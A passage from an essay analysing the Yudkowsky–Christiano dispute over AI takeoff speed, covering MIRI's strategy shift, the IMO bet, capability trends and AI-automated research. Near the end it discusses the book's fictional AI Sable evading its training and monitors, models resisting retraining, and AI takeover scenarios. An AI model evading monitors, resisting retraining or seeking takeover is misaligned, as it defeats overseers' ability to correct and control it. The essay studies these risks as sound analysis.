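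The event that changed MIRI's mind also fits Christiano's picture of takeoff better than Yudkowsky's. A system much weaker than AGI became widely used, which led people to take the danger more seriously. This supports Christiano's picture only to a limited extent, because MIRI was reacting to what policymakers said, and they had not yet done much.

MIRI had once left persuasion to others, but it now wanted to be blunt in public. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it had chosen this tone deliberately, rejecting the suggestion that it did not know how to deal with the media. It valued a reputation for stating a clear aim honestly, so it accepted that some people would ignore or exclude it at first. Its remaining agent foundations researchers left that year to continue their work independently. According to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*, MIRI was by then focused on communication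 and policy and had enough money for about two years.

MIRI still publishes no complete account of its work and spending. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said this is because MIRI wants to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. The employee confirmed that MIRI had made its research private for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but said this was not why it withholds a full account.

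### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AIs instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody knows how to give one a particular goal. They compare the first critical try to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair once it has left. Critics dispute whether the argument needs an abrupt jump in ability.

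That November, Aaron Scher and other members of MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is the most detailed statement of what MIRI wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit training, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

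| What the draft covers | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations | Banned |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Registered and monitored |

These limits are low. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about 20 times the proposed maximum. The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A thousand hidden chips would take about a month, so inspectors must be able to find clusters of that size.

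Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computation. If they become three times as efficient each year, after four years a developer could get as much from 10²⁴ operations as from about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore restricts research too, which matches Yudkowsky's 2022 condition that software progress stop along with hardware progress. A halt to research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can do research in private. The draft allows members to act against anyone who continues the research, including by sabotage or armed attack.

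As of late 2026, MIRI still asks governments for an enforced international halt on building more capable AI systems until people understand how to build them safely. By MIRI's reasoning, the delays and safety thresholds that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that November would fall well short, because if the deadly problems do not appear in weaker systems, a developer could meet every such requirement and still fail on the first critical try.

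Scher and his colleagues partly share Amodei's doubts about whether a stop is feasible. They thought their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately. But they wrote that the political will did not yet exist, and that AI advances could make the agreement less effective the longer countries waited.

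## What AI progress since 2021 says about the forecasts

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary, so most of what has happened since fits both views. But they made a few forecasts that people can now check, and both gave probabilities for one of them.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. They get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI could win gold by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought this was well over five years away, then settled on 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no number.

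Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022, with credibility rather than money at stake. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold-medal standard under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. The "hardest problem" would usually be the sixth, or the third if the sixth was of a type that is easier for machines.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had described slightly different events, since Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained what would make him concede in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept a credible public announcement, provided the AI had existed before 15 July and had solved enough problems completely, with no credit for partial solutions. The AI could write its proofs in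 ordinary or formal language, but had to choose a single final proof if it used ordinary language. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano said he would have given a probability of about 10% if developers had been allowed to keep attempting the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Google announced the same score two days later. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the president of the Olympiad confirmed Google's result, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour because its rules required only one of the two to acknowledge the result. Yudkowsky had won under either wording.

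Christiano lost the bet on gold. But neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under his rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen.

### What one bit of evidence is worth

When an event happens, the odds between two hypotheses should change by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the medal doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won, the odds would have moved towards Christiano's view by a factor of about 1.1 (92% to 84%), or an eighth of a bit.

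| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view before the result | After a gold medal | If no AI had won gold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |

Even these modest changes are too large for a judgement about takeoff. The calculation assumes that each man's number follows from his theory, but each had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most. One reader suggested changing the odds by a factor of about 1.05, which would move someone from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that a factor of two was unreasonable as general advice.

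He had nevertheless said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard", or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social facts than on slow, smooth scaling. He said he would change his mind less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. He also thought the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

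Christiano's error was somewhat worse than the gold medal alone suggests. He had mainly worried about a more traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. Instead, general-purpose language models won gold with ordinary written proofs in a year that required 35.

However, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the problems gave the models little chance to show anything new. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the first five problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. In May, Google's model had solved a problem rated 30, and the year before, DeepMind's specialised AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Epoch thought the real advance was in reliability, because the new models had one submission each and completed five proofs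 without a logical gap.

Two rival companies also reached the same score within days of each other, using somewhat different methods. This looks like the competitive industry Christiano described, in which no company has a long lead. OpenAI's success began with a small team and an idea that few people believed in, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of invention. But that team worked at one of the best-funded labs in the world, so its idea did not come from a neglected part of the field.

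Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and other forecasters had been much further off. In one set of forecasts, the median date for a gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. The result suggests that people underestimated how soon AI would become good at mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how AI will go from human ability to far beyond it.

### Coding assistants, investment and world output

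In September 2021, Christiano made a forecast closer to the centre of the dispute. He told Yudkowsky to expect "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, and so on, and said they would be speeding up programming very significantly before any catastrophe. In the same exchange, they disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Yudkowsky said it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, and he expected various jumps in its ability over the following years. Christiano thought it was still almost useless and that each doubling in scale would make it a little better.

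Coding assistants improved through a long series of commercial releases, as Christiano expected, and programmers found them useful well before the assistants could work alone. Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to disprove, because he did not say how large a jump had to be to count.

But he was right to expect obstacles between AI's abilities and their economic effect. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

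Their forecasts differed more clearly on investment. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected investment, and probably revenues too, to reach something like trillions of dollars before AI transformed everything. Yudkowsky said all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

By 2026, spending had moved a long way towards Christiano's forecast. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had spent $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were expected to spend $725 billion in 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The two-year total of over $1.1 trillion includes computing for other purposes and is not research spending. Revenue is still far from trillions. The highest figure reported for OpenAI, nearly $70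 billion a year, came from unnamed sources (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Still, investment on this scale before AGI is more like what Christiano described.

Yudkowsky's best-known economic forecast was that world output would stay on trend until the world ended. It has stayed on trend so far, growing by a little over 3% a year from 2022 to 2025 on the International Monetary Fund's estimates. But Christiano did not expect the four-year doubling of output that defines his slow takeoff to have happened by now. In early 2022 he gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. If, for illustration, Yudkowsky's view implied a 99% chance of ordinary growth through 2025 and Christiano's implied 95%, observing that growth would shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.04.

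### Smooth on one measure, sudden on another

Whether AI has progressed in jumps depends on the measure, as Christiano and Yudkowsky found in November 2021 when they argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that, if the reports were true, the program falsified Christiano's view. Rohin Shah pointed out that it scored about 2.8 times as well as the previous best system, which did not seem crazy to him. Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) agreed that this was the wrong comparison and that they should ask how much more data the older system would need to do as well.

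One estimate put the gain at fourfold. Christiano guessed that the field had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, so this was no great surprise. He said that a big application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He expected far more work to go into anything close to transformative AI than had gone into the language models of 2021. The major general-purpose systems since then have come from large, heavily funded laboratories, which supports his view on this point, at least for systems below AGI.

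The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best evidence for steady progress. The leading model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year. Extrapolating from 2023 would therefore have produced forecasts that were too low, though by late 2024 the same method would have been about right.

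Progress on ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, released it in March 2026. People can solve all of its interactive puzzles, but the best AI at the time scored 0.5%. On 3 September, the leading score was 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A percentage can exaggerate or hide changes because it cannot go below zero or above 100. A common correction is to convert a score *p* into the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

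| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

On this scale the best score rose by roughly one unit a month throughout, so the apparent leap becomes almost a straight line. But three results from two companies can't establish a trend, and we chose the scale after seeing them. Yudkowsky made the same complaint when Christiano measured Go programs in stones. The score also depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's tools for managing long contexts.

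METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no upper limit in principle. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

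The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the full series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which reduced recent values by up to 20%, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows 8-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

This progress was gradual in the sense that it stayed close to an exponential curve, though the curve became steeper. METR gives a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A model with a horizon of 20 hours could look much the same as one with a horizon of 200, so METR's measurements could miss a jump at this level, where it would be most important.

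### From two camps to a distribution

In 2023, Davidson tried to express the dispute as a disagreement about quantities. His model uses effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so halving the operations needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips. In his central case, training an AI that can do every cognitive task takes about 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and training one that can do 20% of tasks takes about 10,000 times fewer.

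Takeoff in this model lasts as long as developers take to close that gap. They would need four years if effective compute grew tenfold each year, or about three if it grew twentyfold. Growth speeds up during takeoff because investors spend more and AI takes over some of the research. A gap of only tenfold would close in about nine months at the faster rate, so the model can represent Yudkowsky's intuition with a small gap and Christiano's with a larger one. Davidson ran the model with many combinations of inputs and reported probabilities for different lengths of takeoff.

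This is better than asking which camp is right, but nobody has measured the gap. Developers also can't easily tell whether AI has passed the 20% mark, because Davidson defined it by what AI could readily automate, and companies may take years to adopt AI that is already available. Progress since 2023 is therefore a much better test of his assumptions about investment and computing than of his takeoff forecast.

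In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden considered what would happen if AI fully automated research on its own software while the supply of chips stayed roughly fixed. They estimated about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. By these estimates, a very abrupt takeoff is a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

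Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since relied more on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that these horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. This approach uses evidence that Davidson did not have in 2023, but it is subject to the uncertainty about time horizons beyond 16 hours.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most important evidence for takeoff would be a change in the speed of AI research. In September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that his test was whether AI had doubled the pace of the entire field, with all its bottlenecks. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky about what would happen before that, Christiano predicted that AI would get continuously and measurably better at making further AI progress without human help. Yudkowsky thought that at some sufficiently high level things "go whooosh",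 as they did when humans evolved from earlier hominids.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic was assessing its own product in both cases, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure.

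Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed. If the total amount of work stayed the same, research would take 74% as long, or go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Writing 80% of the code doesn't achieve that if researchers spend most of their time choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. But this calculation leaves out the extra experiments that companies may run because AI labour is cheap.

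The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is ambiguous in the same way as the ARC scores. Anthropic counts work only once Claude leads it, so many kinds of task could cross that threshold at about the same time even if Claude improved steadily.

Other evidence suggests that AI research still depends heavily on people. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis et al. (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the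 engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

All this is better evidence for Christiano's intermediate stage than anything available in 2021. AI already contributes to AI research while people still do much of it, and its contribution has grown with successive models. But none of this evidence shows that the entire field is moving twice as fast.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

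Christiano expected that once AI contributed about as much to research as people did, it would take roughly another year to become twice as useful. This forecast cannot be tested yet, because these figures show AI contributing much less than people do. Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement has a threshold cannot be tested yet either, since progress below the threshold might look as steady as it has so far. The incidents of 2026 cannot test his prediction about concealment, because it concerns AIs that are sure nobody will catch them.

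The forecasts about economic output may remain untested until very late. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on whether there would be several years of fast growth before the end of the world. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted the terms were unsatisfying because Yudkowsky would find it very hard to win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

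## How tightly takeoff views and strategies were linked

In a 2020 discussion of takeoff, one participant wrote that MIRI's arguments for a fast takeoff deserved close examination because "a substantial fraction of all resources going into AI safety" seemed to depend on them. The participant thought that if fast takeoff was plausible at all, no other disagreement mattered nearly as much for deciding what to work on. But they allowed in the same comment that MIRI might consider its approach best even if takeoff was slow.

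In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander argued that the slower people expect takeoff to be, the more they should work on steering governments and companies rather than on getting every technical detail right in advance. Like Christiano, he thought a slow takeoff would give people warning and practice, but he added that nobody would be in overall control of it. In a fast takeoff, alignment theory would have to be ready beforehand, and whoever had the first system could act without lobbying a government.

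Until about 2020, this rule fits MIRI, which expected an abrupt takeoff and worked mainly on theory. The rule implies the opposite of what happened next. MIRI turned from research to governments, while companies that expected continuous progress did much of the technical work. If MIRI made this change because it no longer expected the theory to be ready and saw stopping AI development as the only option left, then the failure of the research changed its strategy, and its view of takeoff only made that failure seem more final.

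Alexander did not apply the rule strictly himself. He thought everyone was uncertain enough that they should prepare for both kinds of takeoff, and compare their probabilities only where there was a real trade-off. He ended with a commenter's view that gradual takeoff could be more frightening, because the world would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans.

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research, also put takeoff near the centre of the dispute. In notes from September 2021, published with the debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano, he wrote that the main crux seemed to be what kinds of cognitive system are possible and what this implies about takeoff. But he was describing what the two sides disagreed about, and they may have had other reasons for acting differently.

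If takeoff views led to the strategies, we would expect the views to have come first and people to have cited them as reasons. We would also expect people with the same view to have chosen similar strategies, and other beliefs or interests not to explain those choices better.

### Which came first

Christiano proposed prosaic alignment in 2016 and was already writing about amplification in 2017, so his 2018 essay on takeoff did not prompt either. But the essay may have set out beliefs he already held, and those beliefs could have shaped his research programme. He and Yudkowsky were disagreeing in 2016 about what people could learn from the failures of weak systems, and Yudkowsky had argued with Hanson about takeoff in 2008.

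OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages a year after the essay, but cited misuse as its reason. It made takeoff part of its public strategy only in 2023, after years of releasing models. A justification given after the fact can be sincere and still be poor evidence of the original motive. Brundage's objection to OpenAI's 2025 account of its own history is another reason to doubt the company's later explanations.

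MIRI's timing is harder to reconcile with the strong claim. Yudkowsky has believed in an abrupt takeoff since at least 2008, but did not publicly demand a worldwide halt until 2023. Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible* (2025) that he founded the organisation to build a superintelligence rather than to prevent one. A belief he held throughout those fifteen years cannot by itself explain the change of strategy. MIRI's own documents point to other factors: its timelines became shorter, its research failed, and policymakers became more willing to listen.

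### "Everyone still dies"

In his 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical scenario that met the essay's definition of slow takeoff. Someone uses an advanced successor to GPT-3 on Twitter to persuade voters in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles over four years before anyone builds an AGI that ends the world. In the log he and Christiano published, Yudkowsky concluded, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

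He gave the same verdict on a scenario in which a company makes money from a superhuman translator for six months before the end. The next day he considered a scenario that fit Christiano's view even better, in which dozens of competitors advance through many small innovations and all know which path leads to AGI. He wrote, "I do think everybody still dies in this case."

Yudkowsky accepted a four-year doubling of output, and even a crowded industry with steady progress, but he still expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" from the AI. His pessimism therefore did not depend on takeoff being fast in Christiano's sense, though it might still have depended on AI's behaviour changing too abruptly for anyone to correct it.

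In another passage of the commentary, Yudkowsky expected that before any AI understood its situation well enough to avoid everything its operators would object to, a weaker one would understand enough to avoid some of those things. Most operators would be pleased. Any who recognised the warning and tried to align the system would fail, and if they then held back, somebody else would go ahead. In this scenario, people die even though they get a warning and some of them act on it, because alignment is too hard and a competitor continues.

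Christiano expected a slow takeoff but put the chance of a fast one, by his own definition, at about 30%, close to the one in three that Alexander reported. He gave perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined. He had set his threshold for a fast takeoff to be more abrupt than anything in economic history, but a reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two precedents in one set of long-run estimates, both from around the agricultural revolution. Each time, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a complete period four times as long. Christiano was sceptical of the numbers but accepted that he had been wrong about the lack of precedent.

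Forecasters on the website Metaculus held much the same view. When Alexander wrote in 2022, they gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about four percentage points since the debate. Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, was therefore about as confident in it as the average forecaster, so unusual confidence is unlikely to have led him to his research. His confidence could also have fallen a long way without changing his plans. In the earlier example of plans A and B, anyone who gave slow takeoff more than a 20% chance would choose to learn from weaker systems, if that plan worked half the time.

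Takeoff speed affects some people's estimates of catastrophic risk much more than others'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 98% if takeoff is fast and 95% if it is slow. If the pessimist's confidence in a fast takeoff drops from 90% to 10%, their overall estimate falls only from 97.7% to 95.3%. The same change would lower the estimate of someone who puts the two chances at 50% and 10% from 46% to 14%. This may be why optimists often think MIRI's case depends on fast takeoff and MIRI's staff often deny it. Both groups may be correctly describing what would change their own minds.

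### People who agree about takeoff but choose different strategies

People with similar views of takeoff have adopted quite different strategies, and some have changed strategy without changing their view. The table shows only a selection of cases and simplifies each one.

| Person or organisation | View of takeoff | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017–2020 | Probably abrupt | Technical research, in the hope that a careful project would build AGI first |
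| MIRI, since 2023 | Probably abrupt | An international halt |
| Christiano | Probably gradual, with about a 30% chance of a fast takeoff | Research on aligning AI built with existing methods |
| Shlegeris | Mostly expects it to be gradual | Research on problems that industry will neglect, and better safety practices at AI companies |
| AI Futures Project | Existing trends lead to explosive self-improvement | Public warnings, including a scenario in which developers slow down |
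| William MacAskill | Massive acceleration once AI automates AI research | Many measures at once, including ways to slow the acceleration |
| Google DeepMind | Ability rises smoothly with its inputs, but possibly very fast in calendar time | Building AI while automating safety research |
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | Continuous | Releasing each system and learning from it |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Continuous, but faster than before | Continued development, with limits that rise as safeguards improve |

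MIRI is the clearest case of one view of takeoff leading to two strategies. OpenAI also moved towards restraint while still expecting continuous progress. But Altman came to expect faster progress, so takeoff speed in Bostrom's sense, measured in calendar time, may have influenced him even though continuity did not.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project come close to both expecting continuous progress and wanting a slowdown. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, extends existing trends until AIs begin improving themselves and kill everyone. In an alternative ending, developers slow down and people survive. The forecasters may not recommend everything they describe, so this ending is not quite a demand for a slowdown. Shlegeris said in 2025 that he shared most of the group's beliefs and was working with it. He thought its way of speaking out somewhat resembled MIRI's, though with different arguments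 and policy recommendations.

One commenter who debated Shlegeris that year favoured MIRI's strategy without being fully convinced by its subtler arguments. The commenter thought that even if Shlegeris was right about how AI would develop, there was more than a 50% chance that everyone would die, partly for reasons other than Yudkowsky's. The commenter also thought that governments needed to start preparing immediately, whether or not Shlegeris was right.

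People can expect rapid self-improvement without supporting a halt to AI development, as MacAskill and the labs show. DeepMind considers rapid self-improvement plausible and plans to automate safety research as well. If its staff doubted that AI could do safety research, the same forecast would be a reason to stop.

### Other explanations

Trust in institutions explains some of the differences. Christiano expected people to be "freaking out" before powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky answered that the world had in a sense freaked out about covid too, but had still let American regulators work slowly and had not rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their supplies. He thought Christiano had imagined other people reacting the way readers of his essay would, and added that this was not a comment on hard versus soft takeoff.

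Distrust of governments fits MIRI's earlier plan better than its present one, because a careful project with an aligned AGI would need little help from them. The present strategy, a halt, asks governments to do something extraordinarily difficult, so distrust of them does not by itself lead to it. MIRI adopted this strategy when it became somewhat more hopeful about politics. Shlegeris thinks people can substantially reduce the risk by changing how AI companies behave, without relying much on governments. The commenter who favoured MIRI's strategy doubted this, because nearly every company would have to become very cautious. Even persuading OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would not stop less careful rivals.

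The labs have a commercial reason to release models whatever they believe about takeoff, and to publicise whichever argument supports selling them. But commercial interest can't explain why Christiano and Shlegeris, who worked at nonprofits, also expected people to learn a great deal from weaker systems. Nor does it easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, to their own disadvantage.

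Each group's strategy also depended on what it could do. OpenAI can observe thousands of failures in its models and retrain them. MIRI had no such models, and once its research had failed, its main assets were money, writers and a reputation for having worried about AI early. MIRI also loses little by asking for a halt, whereas a lab that obtained one would have to give up its main business. Shlegeris agreed with a description of his approach as working with limited resources, such as ten safety-minded people at each lab, rather than trying to radically change what resources were available.

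The best alternative explanation for the two sides' different strategies is how hard each thinks alignment is. Both sides had to separate the difficulty of alignment from takeoff speed when they argued about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Whether MIRI's book needs a jump

Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. They want to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She argued that this policy follows from a very specific set of beliefs about AI: that the danger comes from a single superintelligence, that other systems cannot monitor or counter it, and that it can improve its own code so much that its supply of chips hardly matters.

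Collier mainly criticized the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence. She thought this assumed that existing AIs were too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn from them. She argued that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yet the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and Einstein's, and Collier pointed out that it had already spent plenty of time there. When he responded to an earlier version of her review, he denied that his arguments depended on fast takeoff, but he did not persuade her.

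Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He was answering an earlier, stronger wording of Collier's review, which called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms checked this claim against an eight-point summary of the book that another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, had written. The first four points are that superintelligence is possible, that nobody knows how to give it human values, that training will not make it nice, and that nearly any AI will want power. None of them depends on takeoff speed. Harms guessed that Collier was really objecting to the fifth point, that people get only one chance.

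He compared that chance to deflecting an asteroid discovered late. Everything engineers know about spacecraft may be useful, but they still get only one attempt. People could likewise learn from a weaker AI that tried to take over the world and failed, but they would be practising on an easier problem. Harms thought Yudkowsky would call existing alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. He also wanted progress to be slow, because that would help. But he objected to treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow", since *AI 2027* had reached an intelligence explosion by extending trends.

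Harms was right that the number of attempts depends on whether people can recover from a failure, regardless of takeoff speed. But a modified version of Collier's point still holds, because developers with years of relevant practice are more likely to succeed at their only attempt, and continuous progress makes that practice more relevant.

In the discussion under Harms's reply, Collier conceded that part of her wording was "not accurate". She had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from fast takeoff and from discontinuity, but had used the most extreme formulation. She still thought the book's argument needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that existing plans must fail. She agreed that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but thought gradual progress gave people a real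 chance of being fine, which was enough to undermine Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty.

She also doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because that depends on the world as well as on the AI. There could be a very wide range of abilities between outperforming human experts and defeating all of humanity, and people and other AIs could still respond to an AI in that range. The biologists she had consulted doubted that an AI could carry out the book's feats of bioengineering without many slow experiments. Her argument resembles Christiano's in 2018 that systems below the dangerous level would have changed the world before a dangerous one appeared.

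Much of the discussion was about Sable, a fictional AI in the book. Its developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it finds a way around its training and their monitoring. Collier read this as an AI waking up with a new ability and a new desire to escape. One commenter replied that Sable was only better at things earlier models already did. In the book, models have had thoughts about avoiding retraining since 2024, and Sable's improvement comes from three advances the commenter considered comparable to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The commenter expected reality to be a bit more continuous than the story.

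Another commenter pointed out that Collier was right about the story containing a sudden jump, since Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats its monitors at the same time. But the commenter added that the authors could have told the story without the jump. An update might have made Sable's reasoning unreadable to its monitors without making Sable more capable. Or its developers might have tested looser restrictions and kept them because Sable behaved well.

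A monitoring tool can go from working to useless even while an AI's ability rises smoothly, which is a difficult point for Collier to answer. It weakens the hope that old safeguards will stay reliable if progress is continuous. But it does not show that developers would fail to notice the change, and the argument that disaster is nearly certain depends on that failure.

### MacAskill's objection

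William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, also criticised the book that month, saying its arguments were worse than he had expected. Rob Bensinger, replying for MIRI's side, took MacAskill to think that everything would be fine as long as AI kept to its trends, and that governments should sit back. Bensinger argued that it was hard to be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions this view required, so the plan to race ahead carried at least a 10% chance of ruin.

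MacAskill denied believing this and said he expected massive acceleration. His best guess was that once AI fully automated AI research, three to five years' worth of progress would happen in one, and he gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion. He had put the risk of AI takeover at 1–10%, and thought people with the same broad strategy might reasonably put it as high as 40%. He said they should use every measure that helped a little, including ways to slow the explosion. The book had also not argued that the risk of ruin was 10%.

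He worried that people who heard only the demand for a moratorium would conclude that nothing could be done. The year before, he had tried to interest someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. He failed because that person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, which they were sure would never happen.

When MIRI's defenders said that current work was insufficient rather than irrelevant, MacAskill asked how they could be so confident, given that researchers might later have AGI's help and might find ways to buy more time. A commenter asked in turn how anyone could be confident that the work would be sufficient. Besides the speed of takeoff, both questions concern how much alignment research is needed, how much of it AI can do, and who should bear the burden of proof.

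In a conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident about what MacAskill thought. He now believed that MacAskill mostly agreed with MIRI on its main priorities, including government involvement, extensive monitoring of computing power, and the possible need for a slowdown. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised the much stronger claim that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone.

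MacAskill's expectations about takeoff did influence his other views on AI. He said that expecting a smaller intelligence explosion might explain much of why his level of optimism differed from that of some colleagues. He also slightly favoured faster AI development now, partly because he thought an explosion that began earlier, with fewer chips available, would be more drawn out. Altman had made a similar argument in 2023. But MacAskill and MIRI favour different strategies, even though both expect AI to accelerate AI research dramatically.

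### What Shlegeris attributed to takeoff

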